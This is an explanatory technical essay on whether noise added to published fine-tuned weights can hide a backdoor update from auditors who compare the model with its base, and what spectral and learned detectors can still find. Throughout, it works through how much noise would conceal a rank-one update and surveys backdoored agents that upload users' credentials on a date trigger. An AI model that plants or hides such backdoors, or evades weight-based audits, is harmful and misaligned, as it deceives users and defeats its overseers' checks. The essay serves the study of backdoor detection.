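# Hiding a fine-tuning update under added weight noise, and what weight comparison can still detect

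## What a weight comparison sees when noise has been added

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers arranged in a few hundred matrices, and fine-tuning changes those numbers a little. Many developers publish the weights of a general-purpose model (the base model), and other people fine-tune it and publish the result. Anyone who downloads both versions can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix, to get the weight difference. Inferring what a fine-tune changed by comparing it with its base model is called model diffing. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) describe it as a promising tool for auditing in *Diff Mining*.

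Auditors look at weights partly because ordinary testing can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays off until a particular input (the trigger) activates it. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, into software agents that do what the user asks but also upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. The agents did this on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger. The backdoored 8-billion-parameter versions had an average score across 18 benchmarks within 0.6 percentage points of the base model's.

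The auditor has little besides the weights of both models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) assumes a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour and has no access to the training data. Kocher and colleagues point out that the fine-tune may also have taught the model several things, some of them harmless. So the auditor has no particular sentence or topic to test for.

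Now suppose that whoever trained the model also adds random numbers to its weights before publishing it. Let W be a weight matrix of the base model, with m rows and n columns, let D be the update that training produced, and let N be the added noise. The suspect model then contains W + D + N, and the subtraction gives

$$Y = (W + D + N) - W = D + N.$$

The auditor has Y but neither D nor N separately.

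### Three questions that noise affects differently

A single non-zero entry in Y shows that the model was altered, but that is of little use when the publisher openly calls it a fine-tune, since, as Pallakonda and colleagues note, fine-tuning always moves the weights. They instead asked whether a suspect model had moved further than it should have. For each backdoored agent, they trained a benign twin with the same recipe on the same conversations, minus the poisoned half. They then measured how far each model's distribution of weight values had shifted from the base, using the highest Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) across all matrices. The 4-billion-parameter twin scored 0.0030 and its backdoored counterpart 0.0067; at 8 billion parameters, the scores were 0.0280 and 0.0410. The larger benign model had therefore moved about four times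 as far as the smaller backdoored one, so no fixed cut-off would have separated the benign models from the backdoored ones. Comparing a suspect with a twin requires the training recipe, which an outsider may not have.

Adding noise can only hurt the hider on this question. When the noise N is independent of the fine-tuning update D, their squared Frobenius norms (the sums of their squared entries) roughly add up, so the fine-tuned model lies further from its base with noise than without it.

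It is harder to tell whether the alteration contains a targeted update, meaning a component that training put there to produce a particular behaviour, and added noise could plausibly prevent an auditor from telling. The auditor needs a null model, which describes how weight differences look when nobody has hidden anything, and must judge whether Y departs from it. Legitimate training can also hide a targeted update. In the backdoored models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built, between 20% and 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor. They warn that in a large fine-tune with a small poisoned share, the strongest parts of the weight difference would mostly reflect the legitimate training. They did not test how quickly detection degrades as that share shrinks.

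To learn what the update does, Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the strongest components of the weight difference into ranked lists of words, so that a model with a hidden habit of bringing up whales should yield whale words near the top. Their controls show that these lists can mislead. For every backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. In the version trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes each matrix along only a few directions, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The ranking showed that training had affected refusal, but it was not evidence that a trigger turns refusal off.

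An auditor may be able to answer one of these questions but not another. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitor fine-tuned models using the strongest directions of the weight difference. They concede that reordering the suspect model's hidden dimensions could defeat this method, but add that the size of the weight difference could then expose the manipulation. The auditor would not be able to tell what the update does, but would have good reason to distrust the model.

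### Small in every entry, strong in one direction

Looking at the entries of Y one at a time is a poor way to search for D. A better one is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into independent components. For the update,

$$D = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0.$$

Each v is an input direction and each u an output direction, all of length one. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The number s is the singular value. If a is the vector of activations that enters the matrix, the update adds

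$$Da = s_1 (v_1 \cdot a)\, u_1 + s_2 (v_2 \cdot a)\, u_2 + \dots$$

to the output. Petrowitsch and colleagues give this a plain reading: v is a pattern in the input, s is a gain, and u is what the matrix writes when the pattern is present. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero.

Compare two matrices of four rows and four columns:

$$A = 0.01\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&-1&1\\ -1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&1\\ 1&1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = 0.01\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

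Every entry of the 4×4 matrices A and B has absolute value 0.01, so both matrices have Frobenius norm 0.04. The rows of A are identical up to sign, and its only nonzero singular value is 0.04, with right singular vector v = (½, ½, −½, ½) and left singular vector u = (½, −½, ½, ½). The rows of B are perpendicular to one another, and all four of its singular values are 0.02. A maps v to a vector of length 0.04 and maps any input perpendicular to v to zero, while B maps every input of length one to a vector of length 0.02.

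The gap widens as the matrix grows. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, entries of size e that line up as in A produce a singular value of 4,096e. Entries of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, so the largest singular value is only about 128e. An update can therefore be far too small to notice in any single weight and still be about 32 times stronger along its own direction than random change of the same overall size.

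Training tends to produce aligned entries, and Zhong and Raghunathan explain why using a simple case. Suppose gradient descent trains a matrix on one fixed input v. Each step changes the matrix by a column vector (the error signal at the output) times the row vector vᵀ. The row vector is the same at every step, so the total change is also one column times one row, which has rank one. A real fine-tune uses many examples, and the input to a given layer shifts as the layers before it change. The total change is then a sum of many such products, and how far it concentrates in a few directions has to be measured.

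A fine-tuning update can look mostly like noise before anyone adds any. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and examined the change in one 8,192-by-3,072 matrix from its fourteenth layer. The change looked like uniform speckle when plotted entry by entry. Of its 3,072 singular values, 30 stood above the threshold they use to separate signal from noise. The distribution of singular values as a whole matched the prediction for pure random noise at 93.1 on a scale where 100 is a perfect fit. Abro and Tahir attribute the random-looking part to randomness that accumulates when training on small batches of examples. Because training produced that part, it belongs to the update D and is separate from any noise N that a hider adds. Other layers and other fine-tunes may differ from this one matrix.

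### Two kinds of noise, three ratios

Isotropic noise adds an independent random number to each weight, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight and no preferred direction. Theorists often start from this kind of noise. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) treats a whole trained matrix as a signal plus a random matrix with independent entries, and *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the related case of a few strong directions on top of noise with variance σ² in every direction. Structured noise is any added noise whose size or direction varies across weights, directions or layers. For example, rounding weights to fewer digits leaves structured error when the rounding step differs between blocks of weights.

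Whether N covers D depends on what one compares, and three signal-to-noise ratios are worth keeping apart.

The entry ratio is the typical size of an entry of D divided by σ. It matters to someone who inspects weights individually or plots a histogram of them.

The direction ratio is a singular value s of D divided by the noise edge, which is the largest singular value of the noise alone. For a large m × n matrix of isotropic noise, the noise edge is close to σ(√m + √n). The ratio matters to an auditor who decomposes Y without knowing which directions to check.

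The output ratio, which is the length of Da divided by the length of Na for a given input a, helps indicate whether the behaviour still works. Isotropic noise adds an output of length about σ√m times the length of a, regardless of a's direction. A rank-one update adds an output of length s times the overlap of a with v, so this output is large on inputs that match the pattern v and close to zero on the rest.

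This example again uses the square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank-one update whose entries all have size e, and adds isotropic noise at two levels.

| | σ = 10e | σ = 100e |
|---|---|---|
| Entry ratio | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Direction ratio | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Output ratio, input along v | 6.4 | 0.64 |
| Output ratio, typical unrelated input | 0.1 | 0.01 |

At the lower noise level, the update can't be found by inspecting entries, but it is well above the noise edge. At the higher level, it is below the spectral detection threshold, the value of s below which the top singular value of Y is indistinguishable from that of noise alone. Raising σ to hide the update also weakens it relative to the noise in the layer's output. The output ratio falls by the same factor of ten because both ratios have s in the numerator and σ in the denominator.

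It is hard to tell from the 0.64 alone how much that weakening matters. The noise in the output spreads over 4,096 directions, while the update's contribution lies entirely along u. For an input of length one along v, that contribution is 4,096e, about 41 times the noise's typical size of 100e along u. If later layers respond mainly to that direction, the behaviour could survive noise that hides the update from the decomposition. But if noise in the other directions disrupts those layers, the behaviour could fail at a much lower noise level.

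### What a successful concealment would need

A concealment works only if three conditions hold in the same model.

The auditor always sees some change, since Y is never zero. The update D goes undetected if an auditor who compares Y with the null model cannot tell it from a weight difference that contains no targeted update. For this to hold, the noise must also fit the null model. If ordinary fine-tunes do not contain much isotropic noise, an auditor may reject the suspect model because of the noise, without ever finding D.

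The model also has to keep its general capability. Noise affects every input, not only those with the trigger, which limits how much can be added. This limit, the noise budget, is the largest size of N relative to W that keeps the loss of capability acceptable.

Finally, the targeted behaviour has to survive, which for a backdoor means firing on the trigger and staying quiet otherwise. Benchmark scores don't show whether it has, and Pallakonda and colleagues measured the two separately. Their backdoored 4-billion-parameter agents scored 5.9 to 6.6 points below the base model on the benchmark average but still fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Staying quiet may be more fragile than firing. When the researchers sampled the agents' answers at a very high temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, firing without the trigger rose from at most 0.6% of prompts to between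 2% and 4%. They did not test noise in the weights, which is a different disturbance but could plausibly also make a backdoor fire without its trigger.

One view is that noise can meet all three conditions, because a model tolerates small random changes spread over thousands of directions, and an auditor who does not know which direction matters cannot pick out a faint one among them. The opposing view is that it cannot, because an update strong enough to control behaviour is concentrated in a few directions, and noise would damage the model or that behaviour before it was strong enough to hide them.

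## The case that noise can hide an update

The informal case for concealment is that fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights by a very small fraction of their size, and models keep working under considerably larger random changes. If both claims hold, some noise levels should be large compared with the update but still harmless to the model.

For an auditor who decomposes the weight difference, "large next to the update" means that the noise edge lies above the update's largest singular value. In a square matrix with n rows, a rank-one update is √n/2 times stronger along its own direction than isotropic noise of the same norm, which gave the factor of 32 in the earlier example with 4,096 rows. Hiding it therefore takes

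$$\|N\| > \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\,\|D\|.$$

At that size, hiding an update with 0.1% of the norm of W requires noise with more than 3.2% of W's norm, a factor of 32. If the update is spread evenly over 16 directions, each direction has only a quarter of the update's norm, and the factor drops to 8. These amounts of noise are not extreme, but whether a language model still works well with them has to be measured.

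This argument covers only one way of looking for D, though. An auditor could run a different test on Y, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet. A much stronger version of the view comes from cryptography, where researchers have proved, under certain assumptions, that no test that runs in a reasonable amount of time can detect certain hidden changes to a network.

### Undetectable with all the weights in hand

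The definition comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. An honest trainer and a malicious one both use random numbers, so each could produce many different models, some more likely than others. A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives one model from either trainer and outputs 1 or 0 as its guess. A backdoor has white-box undetectability if every distinguisher A that reads the complete network, weights included, and runs in polynomial time satisfies

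$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right| \le \lambda^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Here h is an honestly trained model, h̃ is a backdoored one, and λ grows with the size of the problem. Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The bound on the right shrinks faster than one over any power of λ, so for large networks the distinguisher does almost no better than guessing.

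The definition is relative to a particular honest training algorithm, so a backdoor that is undetectable when compared with one training method's models could be obvious when compared with another's.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker, black-box form, in which the distinguisher can only query the model. They achieve it for any model by adding a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. They do not try to hide the check from someone who reads the network, so this result helps little against an auditor who subtracts weights.

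Their white-box results cover much simpler networks. In the random Fourier features method, a network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The trainer draws the hidden weights from a Gaussian distribution, leaves them fixed, and fits only the output weights to the data. The malicious trainer uses the same data and algorithm but draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution. These weights cluster in thin, evenly spaced bands along one secret direction and remain Gaussian in the directions perpendicular to it. Anyone who knows the secret direction can flip the model's answer on an input by shifting the input slightly along it.

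The theorem is that, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm with full access to the weights can tell this network from an honest one. This holds for any data distribution. The shift is also small, changing about d^ε of an input's d coordinates, where ε can be any positive number.

The assumption enters through a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which a test that found the backdoor would solve. A solver receives Gaussian vectors y, each paired with a number z between 0 and 1, and must decide whether every z is random or every z is the fractional part of γ⟨y, ω⟩ plus a little noise, for a secret direction ω and a known scale γ. Other researchers had already proved this at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers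 depends on that task being infeasible.

A singular value decomposition fails here because it measures variance, and the bands are so thin and closely spaced that the weights have almost the same variance along the secret direction as along any other. An auditor with unlimited computing time could still find the bands by searching through directions.

### Sparse PCA and a known base model

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for one-layer networks with random weights and ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. That proof relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Given t samples in d dimensions, the task is to decide between

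$$\mathcal N(0, I) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal N(0, I + \theta v v^\top),$$

where v is an unknown direction of length one with only k non-zero entries. In the second case the samples have variance 1 + θ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Someone who knows v only has to project the samples onto it. Someone who does not could try every possible set of k coordinates, but for d = 4,096 and k = 64 there are more than 10^140 of them. The belief that no fast method exists rests on a link to the planted clique problem, which asks for a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Researchers widely believe that problem to be hard when the group is small, but nobody has proved it.

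Sparse PCA is close to the problem of the auditor who holds Y. If the samples are the columns of the weight difference, the first case is noise alone and the second is noise plus a rank-one update. Either the output or the input direction of that update is sparse, depending on the matrix's orientation.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, use this to extend the result to pretrained image classifiers: a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 (a larger one) and a Vision Transformer. Pretrained networks raise a difficulty that random features do not. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training might have produced, so there is no obvious thing to compare a suspect with. Choudhary and colleagues supply one by adding noise. They compare

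$$W + N \quad\text{with}\quad W + N + D,$$

where N is isotropic noise on selected columns of the classifier's final, fully connected layers and D is a planted rank-one change to the same columns, along a random sparse direction. Subtracting W leaves exactly the sparse PCA problem, so in this proof the auditor gains nothing from knowing the base weights. If sparse PCA is hard and D is weak enough relative to N, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two models apart with an advantage that stays above a fixed constant as the layers grow wider.

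No other result here comes so close to a formal "yes". The auditor holds the exact base model, and added noise does the hiding.

D must be weak enough that θ, the planted variance divided by the noise variance, stays well below k√(log d / t), where t is now the number of modified columns. At k = √d, the least sparse case that the assumption covers, this limit is √(d/t) up to a logarithmic factor, which is roughly where a planted direction begins to show in an ordinary singular value decomposition. The hider therefore can't plant anything much stronger than what an ordinary decomposition would miss. By the theorem, more sophisticated tests would miss it too, provided they are fast.

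Choudhary and colleagues also tried this on three image datasets. The noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The planted change reduced accuracy more, by less than 1.5 points for the Vision Transformer and by up to 9.1 for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the models assigned between 93.5% and 99.6% of triggered images to the attacker's chosen class. On traffic signs, they did so for only 60.8% to 75.0%, with large differences between runs.

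Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 on these models, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All three try to reconstruct a trigger, and none subtracts the base weights. Their results are therefore weak evidence about weight comparison, so the argument there depends on the theorem.

The theorem gives no numerical bound for a layer of any given width. It shows only that the bound eventually goes to zero, which is weaker than the bound in Goldwasser and colleagues' definition. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the planted clique conjecture comes without a rate, and that algorithms faster than exhaustive search already exist for sparse PCA. Their bound also grows in proportion to the number of modified layers, which they hold constant. Holding it constant is reasonable for the last few layers of a classifier, but less reasonable for a language model with an update in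 several hundred matrices.

### Undetectable by any test at all

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) remove the limit on the auditor's computing time. Their networks can be deep but must meet three conditions. The first layer is a Gaussian matrix with m rows and n columns, where n is much larger than m, and training never changes it. The later layers together cannot stretch or shrink differences between their inputs by too much. The network's inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range.

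Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest advantage any test could have in telling the two apart, however long it ran. A first layer that compresses n = 10,000 inputs to m = 100 would give a distance on the order of 0.1, so the guarantee is not especially strong at moderate sizes. They also give a fast test with about this advantage.

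A matrix with far more columns than rows sends many input vectors almost to zero. The first layer of every honest model has such vectors, but finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. A trainer who controls the random draw can arrange to know one in advance. An auditor inspecting the weights can't tell the resulting matrix from an honest model's, which has such vectors too.

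This is a very strong form of hiding, though the hidden capability is modest. Adding the secret vector to any input changes the input considerably but leaves the model's output almost the same. The trainer could use this to create a false match in an image-matching system, but not to make the model perform a chosen behaviour, such as uploading a user's credentials.

Bogdanov and colleagues make a related criticism, that Goldwasser and colleagues never showed that their backdoor gives its owner an advantage over outsiders. The version based on Continuous Learning With Errors gives none, because an outsider without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even better.

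### What the auditor compares against

Two of these results are much less worrying if the auditor has an honestly trained base model. Goldwasser et al. and Bogdanov et al. both compare a suspect network with a distribution of freshly trained networks. Suppose a publisher claimed to have fine-tuned a public network but had actually redrawn its first layer as these theorems describe. The new layer would be an independent Gaussian matrix, and the difference between two such matrices has a norm about 1.4 times that of either one. Subtracting the base weights would therefore reveal the replacement, even though nobody could prove that the new layer contained a backdoor. The theorems are more worrying for base models, which have no earlier version to compare with.

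Choudhary and colleagues' result still holds after the subtraction, but it depends on what counts as clean. Their reference models are copies of the base with noise added, and they acknowledge that no benign training pipeline has to produce such models. They argue that a noisy copy which gives the same answers as a clean model is itself clean, so a sound detector must not reject it. This definition is fair if the auditor's job is to decide whether a backdoor exists. An auditor who decides which models to admit could instead reject both the harmless noisy copy and the backdoored one for their noise alone, which is consistent with the theorem. This would cause false alarms, which would matter if many honest publishers released weights with similar noise.

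The claim that a noisy copy "gives the same answers" is also harder to make when the model writes text. For classifiers, Choudhary and colleagues assume that the top label usually beats the runner-up by some margin and that the noise is too small to close the gap. In their tests, the noisy copies agreed with the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of images. A language model makes a new choice at every token, which is a word or piece of a word. If each choice agreed independently 99.97% of the time, a 500-token answer would be identical in about 86% of cases. The noisy model may be just as harmless, but a proof would need a different definition of "the same answers".

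*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives a white-box result for language models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far from practical and that the honest models the backdoored ones are compared with must also contain obfuscated circuits. An ordinary fine-tune of a public model contains no such circuits.

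People who build detectors tend to accept a limited form of the theoretical point. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that because undetectable backdoors exist, no detector can be complete, and one can only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors.

### Triggers that training installs

The adversaries in all these proofs construct weights directly or control the random numbers used to produce them. In a fine-tune, gradient descent produces D from examples, so the person who wants the behaviour has much less control over D. The proof by Choudhary and colleagues requires a direction chosen at random, independently of the base model, with random Gaussian coefficients along it, which training does not guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors installed by poisoning the training data would not be undetectable, because earlier researchers had found traces of such backdoors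 with spectral methods. Khilar (2026) recovers trigger words from small fine-tuned models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, and attributes the difference from the impossibility results to their assumption that the adversary constructs the weights.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turns this difference into a theorem. Let V(x) be 1 when the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains on a set S of inputs labelled according to V, and the resulting model misbehaves when it recognises the trigger. Write B(M, x) = 1 if the model M misbehaves on x. Then

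$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

is a procedure that learns V from labelled examples. Its error rate is no higher than the larger of the backdoor's two error rates, failing to fire on triggers and firing without one. So a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain an equally good copy of the trigger rule. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way in the first place.

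Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the secret was a list of 16 weights. An input counted as a trigger when its weighted sum, modulo 1,024, was at least 512. In one version, the secret weights picked out a single position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacked models separated new triggers from other inputs with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's reconstructions reached 0.85 to 0.93. In the other version, all 16 weights were random. The attacked models fitted their training examples fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87, but both they and the defender were at chance on new ones. Both versions had a secret key, so secrecy alone didn't protect the trigger.

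Kaneko's proof doesn't use the suspect model's weights, because the defender trains a fresh model. Noise that doesn't depend on the trigger counts as part of the training procedure's randomness, so the proof still applies to any model whose backdoor works after the noise is added. Such noise therefore cannot make the trigger rule harder to learn from examples than it was to install. But because the proof doesn't use the suspect model's weights, the theorem doesn't help an auditor find D inside Y. Kaneko states explicitly that the theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, which is different from detecting that a backdoor exists.

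The proof assumes that the trigger rule affects training only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. It doesn't cover a hider who trains the behaviour in and then uses knowledge of the trigger to edit the weights. The defender also needs to know the training procedure.

The most demanding assumption is that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests these could come from adversarial testing or investigating an incident, but an auditor who has just downloaded a model has done neither. Kaneko's theorem doesn't contradict the one by Choudhary and colleagues, because their auditor sees every weight but not the trigger.

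Kaneko tried to obtain the examples from the model, using an existing method that searches for inputs likely to set off the backdoor. The triggers were sets of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the number of examples needed roughly tripled. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The search also used the backdoor's fixed reply, which an auditor who does not know the hidden behaviour would have to discover first.

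## The case that a deliberate update stays visible

The strongest theorems in favour of concealment don't cover updates from ordinary training, which tend to line up along a few directions. People who expect an update to stay visible argue that this alignment lets a test distinguish the update from random noise by combining enough entries of the weight difference, however small each entry is.

The earlier example of a square matrix with 4,096 rows shows how much combining entries helps. The update has rank one and entries of size e, and the noise has σ = 10e, so any single entry of Y is nearly all noise. Suppose an auditor knew the sign of every entry of D and added up all 16.8 million entries of Y, after flipping the sign of those where D is negative. The update would contribute 16.8 million times e. The noise would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 4,096σ, or 40,960e, so the update's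 contribution would be about 410 times as large.

A real auditor doesn't know the signs and has to use the singular value decomposition to find the best-fitting pattern. Because some pattern always fits the noise fairly well by chance, the update exceeds the noise edge by a factor of only 3.2 in this example, which is still enough to detect it clearly.

### Turning a weight difference into a monitor

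Zhong and Raghunathan built a working detector on this idea. In each layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's for two matrices, the attention block's output projection and the MLP block's down-projection. Both matrices write directly into the activations that later layers read. They take the singular value decomposition of each difference and keep the output directions u for its 20 largest singular values. That gives 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers.

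These directions then serve as monitors while the model runs. For every token, the method computes the cosine similarity between the activation vector a and each direction,

$$\cos(a,u) = \frac{a \cdot u}{\|a\|\,\|u\|},$$

and keeps a record of the lowest and highest values so far. If a new input contains a token outside that range on any direction, the method flags the input and widens the range. Zhong and Raghunathan set the initial ranges with ordinary conversations from two public collections, WildChat and UltraChat. They needed no examples of the backdoor.

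False alarms become rarer as the number of samples grows. Among n similar samples, the newest has a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound drops below 1% only after about 256,000 samples. The actual rate may be much lower, because one unusual input can set new extremes on several directions at once.

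The tests covered nine setups, including LoRA, fine-tuning of all the weights, and poisoned human feedback. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions the first time they appeared, with false positives below 1%. Khilar quotes a wider range for the same method, 56% to 100%, which may come from a different version of the paper. The method was less reliable on three models that developers had trained to forget a subject, detecting 36.21% to 95.42% of inputs about the forgotten material. This suggests that a fixed trigger is easier to catch than a change spread over a whole topic.

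These rates are for inputs, so the monitor catches a trigger only when somebody uses it. An auditor who has only the two sets of weights can compute the directions but has no triggered input to test against them. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit three popular instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found signs of training on mathematical problems, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and checked their findings against the public fine-tuning data for one of the models, OLMo. However, nobody had tried to hide those behaviours.

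The case studies did not involve adding noise to the weights, but one suggests what noise might do. In a model backdoored through poisoned human feedback, a single direction, only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Noise hides weaker directions first, so a moderate amount could hide this one and leave the strongest visible. The auditor would still know that training had changed the matrix but would lose a good monitor for the trigger. The full method uses many directions and might catch the trigger through another.

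Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the same procedure to the suspect's weights without subtracting the base model. This is closer to a noise test, because the base weights cover the update. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. In Khilar's small models, a clean fine-tune changed the scanned weights by 0.06% to 0.11% of the base norm, so the base weights were roughly a thousand times larger than the change. It is surprising that detection worked for any model under such conditions, but perhaps some backdoors act along directions that are already strong in the base model. Base weights also have structure, so their effect is only a rough guide to that of isotropic noise. Still, the result shows that a working backdoor can be hard to find under a large enough covering matrix, and that subtracting the base matters a great deal.

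### Classifiers trained on backdoored adapters

LoRA stores the update to each weight matrix as a product of two narrow matrices, D = BA, whose rank r is often 16. People share these matrices in small files, called adapters, without the base model. An auditor who downloads an adapter can compute D without subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned ones.

Several detectors learn to recognize backdoored adapters from examples. For *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) assembled 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier on their weights. It reached 99% accuracy on adapters for classification tasks and 100% on adapters for text generation. It also worked without retraining on types of attack, fine-tuning methods and adapter ranks not in its training data.

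Sun and colleagues then tested whether altering an adapter could fool the classifier. They tried Gaussian noise and four standard attacks (FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and C&W) that use a classifier's gradients to find changes that push it towards a wrong answer. They report that the classifier was highly robust to all five. This is the closest published test of whether noise hides a targeted update, and it suggests that an auditor could still detect one.

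The classifier's result leaves much of the question open. Its robustness matters only at noise levels where the adapter still does its job and the backdoor still fires, because noise that destroys either one hasn't hidden a working backdoored adapter. The classifier also depends on a large collection of labelled adapters, so its success is weak evidence that an auditor with only one suspect model and one base model could do the same.

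Noise on an adapter also differs from noise on a full weight matrix. If someone adds random numbers E and F to the two factors, the product becomes

$$(B+E)(A+F) = BA + EA + BF + EF,$$

which still has rank at most r. For r = 16, the disturbance and the update share 16 directions at most. Isotropic noise on a matrix with 4,096 rows spreads over all 4,096, and it is this wide spread that is supposed to hide a faint direction.

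A simpler detector shows which properties of an update carry the signal. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, examined one layer and computed five numbers for each of its four attention matrices. Two of them measure size: the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm. Two measure concentration:

$$E = \frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \quad p_j = \frac{s_j}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

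E is the largest singular value's share of the total, and H, the entropy, is low when a few singular values dominate. The fifth number, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of the update are unusually large. The 20 numbers for each adapter go into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of them.

For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the detector was trained on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters. It then classified 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters without error. Concentration was more informative than size. When each measure was used alone and averaged over the four matrices, E had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, compared with 0.57 to 0.61 for the Frobenius norm. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

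The perfect score may overstate how well the detector would work in practice. The new adapters came from the same datasets and used the same two triggers as the training examples, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not try to evade the detector. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 benign adapters, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. At that rate, scanning the hundreds of thousands of adapters on public hubs would wrongly flag thousands.

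Isotropic noise would change these measures greatly. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 non-zero singular values, so E cannot be below 1/16, or about 0.06. For pure isotropic noise in a square matrix with 4,096 rows, E is about 0.0006. Merging an adapter into the base weights and then adding such noise would lower the concentration that this detector relies on. But the weight difference would no longer resemble any rank-16 adapter, which would itself be suspicious if the publisher claimed to have used LoRA.

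### When the noise is the evidence

The same reasoning applies to full fine-tunes. If an ordinary fine-tune changes the weights by 0.1% of the base norm, noise at 5% is fifty times as large. An auditor could hardly miss the noise, because the 16.8 million entries of a single large matrix are enough to estimate σ to within about 0.02%.

A hider can't use quieter noise if the update is concentrated, because hiding a rank-one update in a matrix of this size takes noise with 32 times the update's norm, as calculated earlier. Noise with the same norm as the update would hide it only if the update were spread evenly over more than 1,000 directions, a quarter of those available.

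This argument has a gap, because the targeted update may be only a small part of what fine-tuning changed. If its norm is a fortieth of the whole, noise as large as an ordinary fine-tune would hide it. The norm of the total change would then be only about 40% larger than without noise, and differences in training recipe could easily explain that increase. Experiments still have to test whether such a small update can control behaviour under that noise.

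Khilar did add noise that matched a clean fine-tune in size. The detector ranks the words and word pieces in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on each one, compared with clean fine-tunes. With noise in some of the scanned layers, it still identified part of the trigger in 6 of 8 models, the same as without noise, because other scanned layers contained a strong signal. In 8 further models, the update was outside the scanned layers, which contained only noise. The detector failed on all 8, and the backdoors worked at full strength. This is little evidence about whether noise can hide an update, because the noise and the update were in different layers.

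The distribution of the change across matrices could also reveal added noise. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that in clean adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a typical entry changed 1.7 times as much in one group of MLP matrices as in the attention matrices that compute keys. Isotropic noise with the same σ everywhere would even out such differences. The distribution of singular values within one matrix is less useful, because the full fine-tune that Abro and Tahir examined already looked mostly random.

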